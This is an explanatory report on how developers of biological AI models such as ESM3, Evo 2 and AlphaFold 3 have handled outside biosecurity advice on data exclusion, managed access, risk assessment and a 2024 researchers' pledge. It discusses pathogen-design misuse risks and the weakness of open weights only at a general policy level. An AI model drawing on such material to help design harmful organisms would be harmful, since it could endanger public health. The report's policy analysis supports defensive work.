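# Have developers of biological foundation models followed outside biosecurity guidance?

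## What are biological foundation models, and what can their developers restrict?

A biological foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, which scientists can apply to many tasks. It is one kind of biological AI tool, a category that includes any AI system trained on biological data to predict, analyse or design. These tools help researchers develop medicines, improve crops and engineer microbes for manufacturing. They also worry biosecurity specialists, who work to prevent the deliberate or accidental spread of harmful organisms, because a tool that helps design a useful protein might also help design a dangerous one.

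Biosecurity organizations have therefore asked developers to keep dangerous data out of training, control who can use the riskier models, and assess the potential for misuse before release. Developers have considerable freedom in how they respond. In the United States, no federal law gives regulators broad authority over AI or its use in biology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. The European Union's AI Act governs the most powerful general-purpose models, but it exempts models that serve only scientific research, as Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues point out in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*.

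### What the models take in and give out

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, with one letter for each kind of amino acid. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. A protein language model works on these strings much as a text model works on sentences. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, takes in a partial description of a protein (some of its sequence, structure or function) and fills in the rest. According to Biohub's *ESM3*, which announced the model, the developers turned all three properties into discrete symbols, hid some of the symbols for each protein, and trained the model to predict the hidden ones. To generate a new protein, a user specifies the desired features, and the model predicts the remaining symbols step by step.

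A genomic language model works on DNA, whose four letters, the nucleotides, spell out genes and the stretches that regulate them. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, a research institute in California, takes in up to a million letters of DNA and predicts what comes next. The developers' code page, *Evo 2*, describes a training set drawn from all domains of life, and the review *Foundation models in plant molecular biology* gives the largest version 40 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Such models can be used to assess an existing sequence, for instance by predicting the effect of a mutation, or to write a new one. Unlike a protein model, which processes one gene's product by itself, a genomic model processes a gene together with its neighbours. In bacteria, genes with related functions tend to sit close together, so a gene's neighbours can help indicate what it does. *Semantic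 design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* describes an "autocomplete" test of earlier Evo models, in which the researchers supplied part of a well-known microbial gene and had the model continue it.

A structure predictor has a narrower function. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind built with its sister company Isomorphic Labs, takes a list of molecules and predicts how they fit together in three dimensions, according to Google's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules*. Users enter proteins, DNA and RNA as sequences, and pick drugs, ions and other small molecules by their codes in a standard chemical dictionary, according to *Introducing AlphaFold 3*, a training course from the European bioinformatics institute EMBL-EBI. The model predicts the shape of the molecules the user enters but does not propose new sequences.

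That makes AlphaFold 3 a borderline case for the term "foundation model". *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) calls AlphaFold 3 a protein structure prediction model and ESM3 a biological foundation model. The report, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, still discusses access to the two models together because both developers had to decide how much of their model to share and with whom.

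Frontier LLMs, the leading general-purpose language models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are a separate category. They can answer questions about biology and help plan experiments, but their developers did not build them for biology.

### From a digital design to a physical agent

The abilities that make these tools useful also raise fears of misuse. Carter and Butchello give the example of vaccine development, where a tool that predicts how readily an emerging virus spreads helps people trying to stop the virus but could also help someone make a worse one. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), by a committee of US scientists, considers the use of AI to design toxins and other biomolecules, make existing pathogens more virulent, and design a virus from scratch. Because biological weapons are far older than AI, the committee asked how much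 the new tools add to an existing danger.

Lack of training can keep people from misusing biological tools, but this barrier will weaken if LLM agents get better at running the tools for them. These agents are language models that carry out tasks by operating other software. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, cites evaluations in which agents could already choose and run several biological tools at a basic level.

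None of the models makes anything physical, however. Biologists describe their engineering work as a cycle of designing, building, testing and learning, and the National Academies committee found that AI contributed most to the ideas and designs at the start. A biological threat becomes real only after someone has made the molecule or organism and found out whether it works. The Congressional Research Service also cautions that AI designs may not be viable.

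ESM3 is a fair example of the work between generating a sequence and having a working protein. Its developers used the model to design new versions of green fluorescent protein, which makes some jellyfish glow, then made and tested 96 candidates. Several glowed, including one that was very different from any natural protein but fifty times dimmer than natural versions. The team used the model to redesign that protein, made another 96 candidates, and found several about as bright as natural ones. Whether a protein glows is also unusually easy to check. According to *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet*, researchers generating whole genomes as of spring 2025 mostly compared the statistics of their sequences with those of real genomes, which does not establish that a generated genome could sustain life.

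Governments can also intervene at the laboratory step, through the companies that make DNA to order. A White House policy of November 2026 requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, who must check the customer and the sequence. The Congressional Research Service notes that the duties fall on suppliers and customers, and not necessarily on the developers of the AI tools. These checks lower the risk that a given model adds, but the developer's choices still matter because automated laboratories may in time make building and testing much easier.

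### The parts of a release

A developer can publish all of a model, part of it, or none of it. Carter and Butchello distinguish between the code, the training data and the weights (the trained parameters). They contrast releasing these with hosted access, in which users send requests to a model on the developer's server, often through a programming interface (API), without receiving a copy of the model.

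| Part | What a user can do with it | What control the developer keeps once it is public |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Study how the model works; run it or train it, given the other parts | Licence terms, plus whatever the developer still withholds |
| Training data | With the training code and enough computing power, train an equivalent model | Licence terms; the cost of training is the main barrier |
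| Weights | With the code, run the full model, adapt it and pass it on | Licence terms only |
| Hosted access | Send requests and receive results | Full control: the developer can monitor use, refuse requests and change the service |

The weights matter most, because they hold everything that training produced. A person who has them, along with the code and suitable hardware, can use the model without being monitored, and Carter and Butchello add that such a person can also remove the developer's built-in protections. The developer can't reverse a full public release, because some copy of the model will probably always be in circulation. According to IISD's summary, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026), the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 similarly concluded that misuse of general-purpose AI is harder to prevent and trace when the weights are open.

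An outsider with a model's training code and data could, in principle, train an equally good model if they could afford the computing. ESM3's developers report that training its largest version took more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, and Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI models, puts the cost of a run that size in the high millions of dollars. For a small academic model, cost is barely a barrier. "Open code" may mean the code for training a model or just the code for running a trained one, which is of little use without the weights.

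A licence still applies after a model is published, but it is a legal control, not a technical one. On the download page for a small version of ESM3, *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, EvolutionaryScale asks users to log in and review conditions that limit them to non-commercial use. Such terms restrain people who want to comply and may give the company grounds to sue, but they will not stop a determined wrongdoer who has already downloaded the file.

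Hosted access gives the developer far more control. Simply counting queries can reveal unusual use, and the host can screen requests or ask a heavy user for more proof of identity. Carter and Butchello argue that hosting can also widen access, because many biologists lack both the hardware and the programming skill to run a large model themselves, even an open one. But hosting costs money for as long as the service runs, and scientists who want to inspect a model closely or rebuild it for a new purpose often need the weights.

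Developers can mix these options. EvolutionaryScale released a small version of ESM3 for download and offered access to ESM3 through an API. Google DeepMind runs a public server for AlphaFold 3 but gives the weights only to non-commercial researchers. It did not release everything at once. A note added in November 2024 to Isomorphic Labs' *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life’s molecules* announces the code and weights for academic use.

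### Data exclusion, restricted access and published risk assessment

Most of what biosecurity organizations ask of developers comes down to these measures, which apply at different points in a model's life.

Data exclusion means leaving chosen sequences, such as those of viruses that infect humans, out of the training data for safety reasons. It is meant to make the model perform poorly on tasks involving the excluded organisms. A model trained only on plant genomes doesn't count, because its developers didn't leave out human viruses for safety. Developers have to exclude the data before training, and this is the only measure described here that stays in effect when the weights are made public.

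Restricted access covers any limit on who can use a model or which parts of it they can obtain. Hosted access is the most common technical means, and licences are the legal means. Managed access is a more demanding version in which the developer grants access based on who the user is and how risky the tool is. A low-risk tool may be open to all, while a riskier one requires proof of identity or of a research purpose. Hosted access does not count as managed if anyone can use the API without a check.

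A risk assessment is a documented analysis of how someone could misuse a model, made before the developer decides whether to release it. Epoch AI counts threat modelling, written risk analysis and consultation with biosecurity experts as risk assessment. Carter and Butchello set a high standard for a full assessment, which should weigh what the model can do against the chance that a real person would succeed in using it for harm. This requires knowledge of how weapons programmes work and where they stall. They concede that many developers have neither the expertise nor the money.

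A risk evaluation is narrower than a risk assessment and tests whether the model can perform a particular task that matters for misuse. Evaluators can question an LLM in plain language, but a model of DNA or proteins needs computational tasks. Pannu and colleagues note that the evaluation of Evo 2 reused an existing scientific benchmark. A full test would require making the model's designs in a laboratory, which could cause an accident, so the US government has asked for harmless stand-ins. An evaluation can supply evidence for an assessment, but a developer can do either one alone. It may reason carefully about misuse without running a test, or publish a test score without discussing who might exploit the ability it measures.

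Neither of them is a safeguard, meaning a concrete step meant to reduce misuse, such as excluding data or restricting access. A developer can assess a model, find it risky and release it unchanged. A paragraph in a paper acknowledging "dual-use concerns" is not even an assessment.

Outsiders can count only what developers disclose. Pannu and colleagues report that some companies have kept their biosecurity evaluations private, saying the details might help people who want to cause harm. If a developer has published no assessment, we know that it did not explain its decision publicly, but not whether it considered the risk.

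### What it means to follow the guidance

Uptake means that a developer does what outside guidance recommends, whether or not the guidance was the reason. Outside guidance comes from biosecurity organizations, think tanks and policy researchers who do not build the models. An observer needs only the recommendation and the record of the release to establish uptake.

It is much harder to show that the developer acted because of the recommendation. Companies had reasons to restrict access long before anyone raised biosecurity, and Carter and Butchello observe that many drug developers guard their data and tools because they are proprietary. A firm that sells access through an API may satisfy a biosecurity recommendation without having read it. Evidence of influence would have to come from timing, records of consultation or the developers' own statements, and those statements can be ambiguous.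 On its page, Biohub credits the framework for ESM3's responsible development to the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering and to principles proposed by "the growing community of researchers" in biological design. This gives a motive, but it suggests the influence of fellow scientists at least as much as that of outside advisers.

A measure may also fail to reduce misuse, even if a developer adopted it on good advice. Epoch AI records the safeguards that developers report but did not assess whether they work, and it warns that some are easy to remove. Showing that data exclusion worked, for example, would require testing whether the finished model is poor at the relevant tasks and remains so after people modify it.

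## What have biosecurity organizations asked developers to do?

Biosecurity organizations made general calls for safeguards in 2023 and 2024, and later made more detailed requests about access, assessment and data. The advice is voluntary. The organizations often address it to governments and funders, who could require the measures or pay for them, as well as to developers.

### The general calls of 2023 and 2024

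Sarah Carter and colleagues wrote two early reports for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (October 2023) and *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (November 2024). In August 2024, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, published a method that uses the capabilities of biological AI tools to assess their risk.

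Other advisers soon drew on this work. In December 2024, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security answered a request for advice from the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body responsible for evaluating AI models. Its *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI* cited the 2023 NTI report on ways to trace a biological design back to the model that produced it, and the 2024 report when it divided safeguards into those built into a model and those that limit who can use it. From CLTR it took the idea of a "review-based" assessment, in which experts judge a model's likely abilities without testing its outputs.

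This gave developers terms to use, but little help in deciding what to do with a particular model. In January 2026, Carter and Butchello wrote that there were still few resources to help developers work out which tools were risky and how to respond. Developers and funders they interviewed had often judged the risk of their own tools case by case, with limited guidance.

### Access: NTI's four risk levels

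Carter and Butchello wrote their framework to fill that gap. The developer first rates the tool's risk from 1 (very low) to 4 (high), then chooses between releasing the full model and offering an API. These two decisions determine who should have access.

The risk level depends mainly on how much the tool could help someone cause harm. Carter and Butchello list misuse scenarios for eight kinds of tool, which they adapted from a risk index by CLTR and RAND Europe. Three features can raise a tool's level. The first is that it uses new laboratory data, since a shortage of data limits many models of pathogens. The second is that it can produce working designs very unlike anything in nature, especially if experiments have confirmed that the designs work. The third is that it can handle a wide range of organisms.

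| Risk level | NTI's example | Who may have the full model | Who may use an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A foundation model trained on diverse protein or DNA sequences, without experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model that redesigns a virus used in gene therapy so that patients' existing immunity does not block it, and that is unlikely to work for other viruses | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
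| 4, high | A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

Above level 1, an API lets the developer apply the user checks for one level lower, because the developer keeps control of the model.

Each phrase in the table refers to a set of checks. To establish that someone is an identifiable, legitimate user, the developer runs an automated check of an email address or phone number and looks for evidence of a link to a relevant institution or group, such as an institutional email address or a reasonable explanation of the person's affiliation. If users also need a reason for access, the developer confirms their identity more firmly, for instance by video call or with a government identity document, and checks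 that they belong to the scientific community. For a specific project, the developer looks at evidence such as a grant, or contacts a colleague who knows about the plans.

Carter and Butchello borrowed this approach from companies that sell synthetic DNA, which already screen their customers. Those companies' checks on their riskiest orders often include signed approval from an institution's biosafety officer, and are stricter than even the level 4 checks. A tool connected to laboratory robots might need more oversight, because it could make things as well as design them.

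Suppose a university group builds a low-risk model that predicts whether a protein will bind to a drug, much like NTI's example for level 1. The group can publish the code, data and weights under a permissive licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. It doesn't need to check anyone's identity or run a server. A group that builds a general protein model at level 2 could open an API to everyone or put the weights behind a registration form. If it uses the registration form, the licence should allow sharing only with other identifiable, legitimate users.

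Carter and Butchello ask much more of a company with a level 4 tool. They want it to plan the release before training begins. When a researcher asks for the weights, the company would verify the person's identity, scientific background and project. Its licence would forbid the researcher to pass the model on, and the company could require a signature instead of a click. It could also keep the weights on a protected server where approved researchers can use but not download them. If the company offered only an API, it could skip the project documents, but it would still check each user's identity and reason for access. It would also monitor requests and follow up on unusual ones.

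The examples leave much to judgement. NTI's example of a foundation model is at level 2 partly because nobody has validated it in the laboratory. A developer who makes and tests a model's designs, as EvolutionaryScale did with ESM3's fluorescent proteins, might have to move the model to a higher level, but Carter and Butchello do not say how much higher. They call their guidance a starting point and say developers should not treat the user checks as prescriptive.

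They had a practical reason for this flexibility. Interviewees warned that tests of legitimacy tend to favour researchers at wealthy, established institutions over those at new or poorly funded ones, particularly in the Global South. One interviewee wanted a person to review applications, because an automated check could reject a legitimate scientist with an unusual background. But the more exceptions developers can make, the harder it is for outsiders to tell whether they are applying the checks properly.

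### Assessment: which abilities should worry a developer?

To assess a model's risk, a developer needs some idea of which abilities are dangerous. In a 2024 preprint, *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues at Johns Hopkins and other universities proposed which abilities to treat as dangerous. They published a revised version in *PLOS Computational Biology* in 2025.

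In the journal version, Pannu and colleagues start from US policy on laboratory research, which already identifies kinds of experiment that need review because they could cause serious harm, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or resist treatment. For each kind, they describe an AI ability that might lead to the same outcome, and call it a "capability of concern". For example, if an experiment to help an animal virus infect people would need review, a model's ability to design such a change should be reviewed too.

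Because the list is long, Pannu and colleagues give priority to abilities that could help cause a pandemic in humans, or a similar outbreak among animals or plants. A contagious pathogen can go on spreading after its release, unlike a toxin, which can kill many people but doesn't spread from one victim to the next. Pannu and colleagues acknowledge that this priority differs from traditional biosafety, which pays more attention to common accidents with smaller consequences.

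They also advise evaluators to test for dangerous abilities, whatever the organism, instead of building evaluations around lists of named pathogens. A list gives developers a clear rule, but it can't cover new threats, and modern biotechnology often combines parts of different organisms. A model might pass every test about the listed pathogens and still be able to give a harmless microbe a dangerous trait.

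Besides testing their models, biosecurity organizations want developers to decide in advance what result would be unacceptable and how they would respond, such as by restricting access or removing dangerous information from the model. They also ask developers to disclose these requirements before training and testing a relevant model. Without these commitments, a team that has spent a large sum on a model could find reasons to release it despite a worrying result.

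Pannu and colleagues do not supply the thresholds, and they describe the capabilities on their list as generic. Someone still has to develop a standard test for each one and decide how much ability is too much. At the time of publication, only one of the capabilities had been fully achieved and scientifically validated, so much of the list concerned what future models might do.

### What Johns Hopkins asked the US government to do

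In its December 2024 response, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, where several of the same authors worked, asked the AI Safety Institute to develop a standard set of tests for capabilities of concern, so that each developer would not have to invent its own.

Johns Hopkins also proposed a test that developers could run with existing data. Biologists already use benchmarks that measure how well a model predicts the effects of mutations on proteins. Johns Hopkins recommended that developers of protein design models, genomic models and other models that generate sequences or structures use the viral part of such a benchmark as a safety evaluation. Developers already run benchmarks to show how good their models are, so the extra work would be modest. They can also use the test to help check whether data exclusion works, by comparing a version of the model trained with the excluded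 data to one trained without it.

This approach works because the same abilities are often both useful and dangerous, so a model's score on a beneficial task also indicates how useful it would be to an attacker. But a high score doesn't show what kind of people will use the model, so developers have to consider it alongside other factors when deciding about access.

Johns Hopkins was wary of a more direct approach, in which evaluators try to make a model produce something dangerous. Evaluators often do this with language models, where the usual worry is that the model will make existing information easier to find. But a biological model might produce a new harmful design, in which case the evaluators would have created a hazard themselves. The center recommended testing with harmless stand-ins and limiting publication of the detailed results.

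It also suggested that some assessments happen before anyone builds the model. A review body of biosecurity and AI experts would examine the proposal with the funder, much as institutions review risky laboratory research. It could ask for safeguards or, in some cases, refuse approval. This would save developers from spending money on a model they could not responsibly release. But the reviewers would have to rely on the model's expected abilities, since there would be no model to test yet.

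#### Which models need scrutiny

Most biological models don't need any of this, according to Johns Hopkins. It recommended a risk assessment or a pre-release evaluation for a model that meets any one of these conditions:

- its developer claims that it has a capability of concern;
- its developer trained it on highly sensitive biological data;
- its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> computing operations.

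The computing threshold came from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers of models trained mainly on biological sequences to report to the Department of Commerce if they used more computing than the threshold. The threshold for general-purpose models was a thousand times higher. ESM3's largest version used over ten times the threshold for biological models. Pannu and colleagues note that the incoming administration revoked the order in January 2025, a month after Johns Hopkins sent its response.

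Computing power is easy to measure but only roughly indicates how dangerous a model is. A small model trained on detailed data about a dangerous virus could be more worrying than a huge one trained on harmless bacteria, so Johns Hopkins included the other conditions. It also expected the threshold to need regular revision as developers learned to do more with less computing power.

#### Who should have the weights

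A model that met one of the conditions would face scrutiny, but not automatically restrictions. Johns Hopkins asked the government to write guidelines that would prevent developers from openly publishing the code, data or weights of models found to have a capability of concern, or of models that someone could readily modify to gain one. Developers would offer these models through managed access. Johns Hopkins expected the guidelines to cover very few models.

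However, the Johns Hopkins center wanted closed models to meet standards similar to those for open ones, because people may still find ways to misuse a closed model. On this view, withholding a model's weights is not enough to follow the guidance.

### Data: a narrow set of restrictions

By the time Johns Hopkins wrote its response, the developers of ESM3 and of Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, had left some viral data out of training. The center praised the Evo team's decision and asked the government for formal guidance on which datasets or families of viruses other developers should exclude. Developers were still waiting for such guidance in 2026. Jassi Pannu, the lead author of the paper on capabilities of concern, said in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* that there was no expert-backed guidance on which data posed meaningful risks, so some leading developers were making their best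 guess.

*Biological data governance in an age of AI*, a February 2026 article in *Science* by Pannu and colleagues (Bloomfield, Black et al., 2026), called on governments, funders and other organizations to control data at its source by restricting access to a narrow set of pathogen data. If dangerous data remain freely available, one developer's decision to exclude them does little to stop another from using them.

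More than 100 researchers have endorsed an appeal for a system of data access control, though not necessarily the details of the framework that Bloomfield and colleagues built on it. The appeal followed a conference marking the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar meeting. Axios reported that the researchers had endorsed the framework itself, but according to the abstract of Bloomfield and colleagues' article, they endorsed the earlier appeal.

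*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper with some of the same authors, sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 contains the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Level 1 covers the genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi.

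The higher levels mostly cover data that link a virus to its effects, such as how easily it spreads or how well it resists treatment. Level 2 covers viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, and level 3 covers those likely to infect people. Level 4 covers data about variants that are more dangerous than the known natural forms and come from virus families likely to cause human pandemics. The scheme rates data about effects as riskier than sequences alone because it is hard to predict from a virus's genome what the virus will do.

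Legitimate researchers could still work with restricted data. For the most sensitive kinds, Bloomfield and colleagues propose secure computing environments, where approved scientists run their code on the data and can take out only results that have passed a check. Health researchers already use such systems to study patient records. A developer who trained a model there on highly hazardous data could not take out the raw weights, so the proposal would restrict some models as well as the data. But existing systems have not had to support large AI training runs and might need special computing clusters to do so.

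The proposal would leave most data open. Open access speeds up discovery and lets researchers check one another's work, and wide restrictions would deny those benefits to many people whose work poses little danger. The proposal applies to newly created data, since files already circulating on the internet can't be recalled. Governments would also lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen that was causing a significant outbreak, when rapid sharing can save lives.

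Bloomfield and colleagues also argue that if the most dangerous data were controlled, developers could release more models openly, because outsiders would find it harder to add the knowledge those models lack. A developer who dislikes restrictions on weights might therefore have reason to support restrictions on data.

The case for the levels assumes that a model needs a particular kind of data to gain the matching ability, which its authors acknowledge is uncertain. Some models already predict how well viruses will thrive from sequences alone, without data on their effects. If large models can generalize well from simple data, the levels would need revision. Some scientists have also objected to the whole approach in *Science*. *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, a review of the debate, reports warnings that restrictions could slow research and international cooperation, and doubts about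 whether excluding pathogen data would limit dangerous abilities much.

### Where the advisers agree and differ

All these advisers want most biological tools and data to stay open. They also agree that developers should consider risk before release, and preferably before training. They recognize that small academic groups need help. Carter and Butchello ask funders to provide free or cheap computing for developers who manage access properly, while Johns Hopkins suggests extra grant money for outside evaluations.

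To identify the risky minority of tools, NTI relies on the developer's judgement of what a tool can do, while Johns Hopkins also sets a fixed computing threshold. A large general model that nobody had tested in the laboratory could match NTI's low-risk example and still exceed that threshold. A developer could follow both organizations' guidance, since Johns Hopkins asks only that someone assess such a model, and the assessment might find that registration is enough. But a developer who assigned level 2 without a documented assessment would have satisfied only NTI.

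NTI's misuse scenarios also include toxins and harmful small molecules, but Pannu and colleagues consider these less urgent than anything that could start a pandemic. NTI could therefore assign a high risk level to a toxin design tool while Pannu and colleagues give its evaluation low priority.

Pannu and colleagues reject lists of pathogens as a basis for testing models, yet the data proposal, which Pannu also co-wrote, sorts data partly by virus family. The two tasks differ because an evaluator can test a finished model for an ability, while a database manager has to decide which files to restrict before anyone has trained a model on them.

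### Which requests can an outsider check?

Some of the requests are specific enough to check against a developer's public record. Others depend on a judgement the developer makes in private, or on a standard that does not yet exist.

| Request | What an outsider can look for | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Match user checks to the tool's risk level (Carter and Butchello) | Whether users must register, prove their identity or describe a project | The developer chooses the risk level |
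| Assess or evaluate any model above 10<sup>23</sup> operations (Johns Hopkins) | The computing used and any published assessment | Developers may not disclose either one |
| Keep the weights of models with capabilities of concern off the open internet (Johns Hopkins) | Whether anyone can download the weights | No agreed test shows which models have these capabilities |
| Set thresholds and responses before training (Pannu and colleagues) | A dated public statement | No agreed thresholds exist to compare it with |
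| Exclude highly sensitive data from training (Johns Hopkins) | The developer's description of the training data | There is no official list of data to exclude, and outsiders lack good tools to verify the claim |

The computing threshold is the clearest of these requests because it is a number that doesn't depend on the developer's opinion of the model. User checks are also easy to observe, since anyone can visit a download page and see what users must do to get the model. But an outsider who finds no checks still has to decide whether the tool needed them. If a developer rates its model very low risk and posts the weights, it has followed NTI's access rules by its own assessment, and a critic would have to dispute the risk rating.

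Several of NTI's other requests are too vague to check. Carter and Butchello ask developers to consider biosecurity risks during development and to record what they learn from managing access. A team could do both without leaving any public evidence, so outsiders could not tell whether a team that claimed to have done so really had.

NTI's risk levels appeared in January 2026, after the releases of AlphaFold 3, ESM3 and Evo 2. The levels can be used to assess those releases, but the developers could not have consulted them at the time.

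## What did protein designers pledge to each other in 2024?

In March 2024, scientists who build biological models published their own pledge, *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI*, which contains ten voluntary commitments. It appeared after NTI's first report on AI and the life sciences but before most of the detailed guidance.

### From a summit in Seattle to a public statement

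The pledge grew out of a meeting that the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design hosted in Seattle on 25 October 2023. According to UW Medicine's *Institute for Protein Design holds AI safety summit*, the guests included protein designers, research funders, specialists in cybersecurity and DNA synthesis, and representatives of the White House science office. They planned voluntary guidelines that might include a duty to report worrying research.

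Ian Haydon, the institute's head of communications, sat on the panel that prepared the statement. He told GeekWire (2024) that the organizers' "explicit model" was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists drew up guidelines for the safe use of recombinant DNA.

In January 2024, Baker and the Harvard geneticist George Church described one of the summit's main conclusions in a *Science* editorial, *Protein design meets biosecurity*. They wrote that participants had identified the manufacture of synthetic DNA as a key point of control and had recommended that suppliers screen and record every sequence they make. On 8 March, the organizers announced the pledge at a biomolecular engineering conference in Boston.

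### Who signed

Researchers who actively develop AI for predicting or designing biomolecules could sign the pledge, and the organizers kept a separate list of supporters that anyone could join.

On launch day, Cosmic Log's *Scientists back AI principles for biomolecular design* (2024) reported more than 90 signatories, and GeekWire soon reported more than 100. A week later, Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024) reported 154 from 28 countries. Rosetta Commons, a consortium of laboratories that develop protein modelling software, named Yann LeCun of Meta as a signatory, but he is on the supporters' list, so its total may include supporters. The Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* later reported over 170 signatories, and by 24 April 2025 the statement listed 186.

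The early signatories included Church, the Nobel laureate Frances Arnold and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. GeekWire pointed out that no Google DeepMind researchers were among them. A company spokesperson replied that DeepMind was committed to safe development under Google's own AI principles and had consulted outside experts before releasing AlphaFold. By April 2025, two DeepMind researchers, Lucy Colwell and Vinicius Zambaldi, had signed, as had Patrick Hsu of the Arc Institute and Neil Thomas of EvolutionaryScale. The developers of AlphaFold 3, ESM3 and Evo 2 therefore each had at least one signatory on staff.

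People signed the pledge as individuals, so it does not commit their employers. UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* (2024) states that a signature does not imply an employer's endorsement. A researcher at a company can promise to look for risks in a model but may have no say in whether the company releases it.

It is also unclear which models the pledge covers. The commitments on evaluation refer to "our protein design software", which clearly includes ESM3. AlphaFold 3 is a less obvious case because it predicts structures, although the organizers invited developers of such models to sign. Evo 2 is also less obvious because it generates DNA, although some of that DNA could encode proteins.

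### The ten commitments

The drafters listed possible measures for each commitment, such as evaluating a model before release. These are suggestions, and the statement lets signatories act in ways "appropriate for them".

The first two commitments concern the purpose of research. Signatories promise to work for the benefit of society and to refrain from research likely to cause overall harm or enable misuse (1). Outsiders can't really check this, because each scientist judges what is likely to cause harm. Signatories also promise to support preparation for disease outbreaks and other emergencies (2), for instance by joining response teams, developing vaccines or studying priority pathogens. Outsiders can see this work when it is published, but the pledge sets no minimum.

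The next two commitments concern synthetic DNA. Signatories promise to buy it only from suppliers that demonstrably follow the industry's screening standards (3). This is the most concrete commitment in the pledge. Anyone can check whether a company belongs to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the industry's body for voluntary screening, and a scientific paper may name the supplier. But purchase records are normally private, so nobody outside a laboratory could confirm that it never bought DNA from other suppliers.

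Signatories also pledged to support better screening methods (4). Two signatories at Microsoft, Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann, have done so publicly by working with screening specialists to make checks on DNA orders more reliable as AI design improves. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, describes this work. Showing that someone had broken this commitment would be harder, because a signatory can support better screening in many small ways.

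The fifth commitment comes closest to what biosecurity organizations ask for. Signatories will "continuously evaluate" what their protein design software can do, and will try to identify and mitigate "all meaningful safety and security risks" (5). The drafters suggest evaluating a model before release, resolving any meaningful risks, and limiting release if some remain. The commitment doesn't mention release, but under the statement's principles, developers have a duty to assess and mitigate risks before they share software widely.

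A developer that has published no evaluation may still have kept the promise, because the commitment does not require publication. The pledge also does not define a "meaningful" risk, so two signatories could examine the same model, reach opposite decisions, and both keep the pledge. Signatories promise to support better ways of evaluating their software (6), which might eventually reduce such disagreements. Outsiders could see from research papers which signatories were contributing to that work.

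Signatories made two commitments to monitor the field. They will review its capabilities and risks at "regular, secure meetings" (7), ideally with regulators and others present. The pledge does not specify how often to meet, and an outsider might learn that a meeting took place but not what people said. Signatories will also report worrying research practices (8), such as signs that someone intends to use protein design for harm. The statement mentions "appropriate authorities" without naming any. These reports would probably be confidential, so the public could not tell whether signatories were making them.

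The ninth commitment, to communicate the benefits and risks of research (9), is the easiest to check, because an outsider can read the paper that accompanies a new model and see whether it discusses risks. It is also easy to satisfy, since a few sentences about dual use might be enough. Finally, signatories pledge to revise the document as needed and share it with newcomers to the field (10). Outsiders can check whether the text has changed, but they can't see whether a professor has discussed it with students.

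### How the pledge compares with outside guidance

Both the signatories and the biosecurity organizations want developers to assess risks before release and to restrict a model if the risks are too high. They differ most clearly on training data. NTI's *Research Agenda for Safeguarding AI Bio Capabilities* (2024) proposed sharing sensitive training data only among trusted partners. A few months later, NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024) suggested leaving out data on viruses and toxins. None of the ten commitments is to exclude any data from training. The statement's principles mention training data only in saying that developers should assess the risks of releasing it.

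| Subject | The 2024 pledge | Outside guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | No commitment to exclude data | Exclude or restrict the most dangerous data |
| Access to models | Open, unless the developer finds a meaningful risk that it can't resolve | User checks that become stricter as risk rises |
| Risk assessment | Developers evaluate their own software by methods they choose | Developers or independent experts assess the riskier models, preferably against thresholds set in advance |
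| DNA synthesis screening | Buy only from suppliers that screen, and help improve screening | Governments should make screening mandatory |
| Reporting of concerns | Report concerning research practices, including those of others in the field | Developers that host the riskiest models monitor requests and follow up on unusual ones |
| Openness | A core value; nobody should overstate risks to justify secrecy | Keep most tools and data open, but withhold the weights of models with capabilities of concern |
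| Enforcement | None | Voluntary so far, but some advisers want legal requirements or checks by funders |

The pledge's organizers told GeekWire that they had no plans to police it, so a signatory who ignored it would risk only their reputation. NTI has tried to involve research funders. Organizations that join its *Bio Funders Compact* (2024) promise to review biosecurity before they fund a project and to assess afterwards whether the researchers followed good practice. A scientist who ignored such a review could lose future funding.

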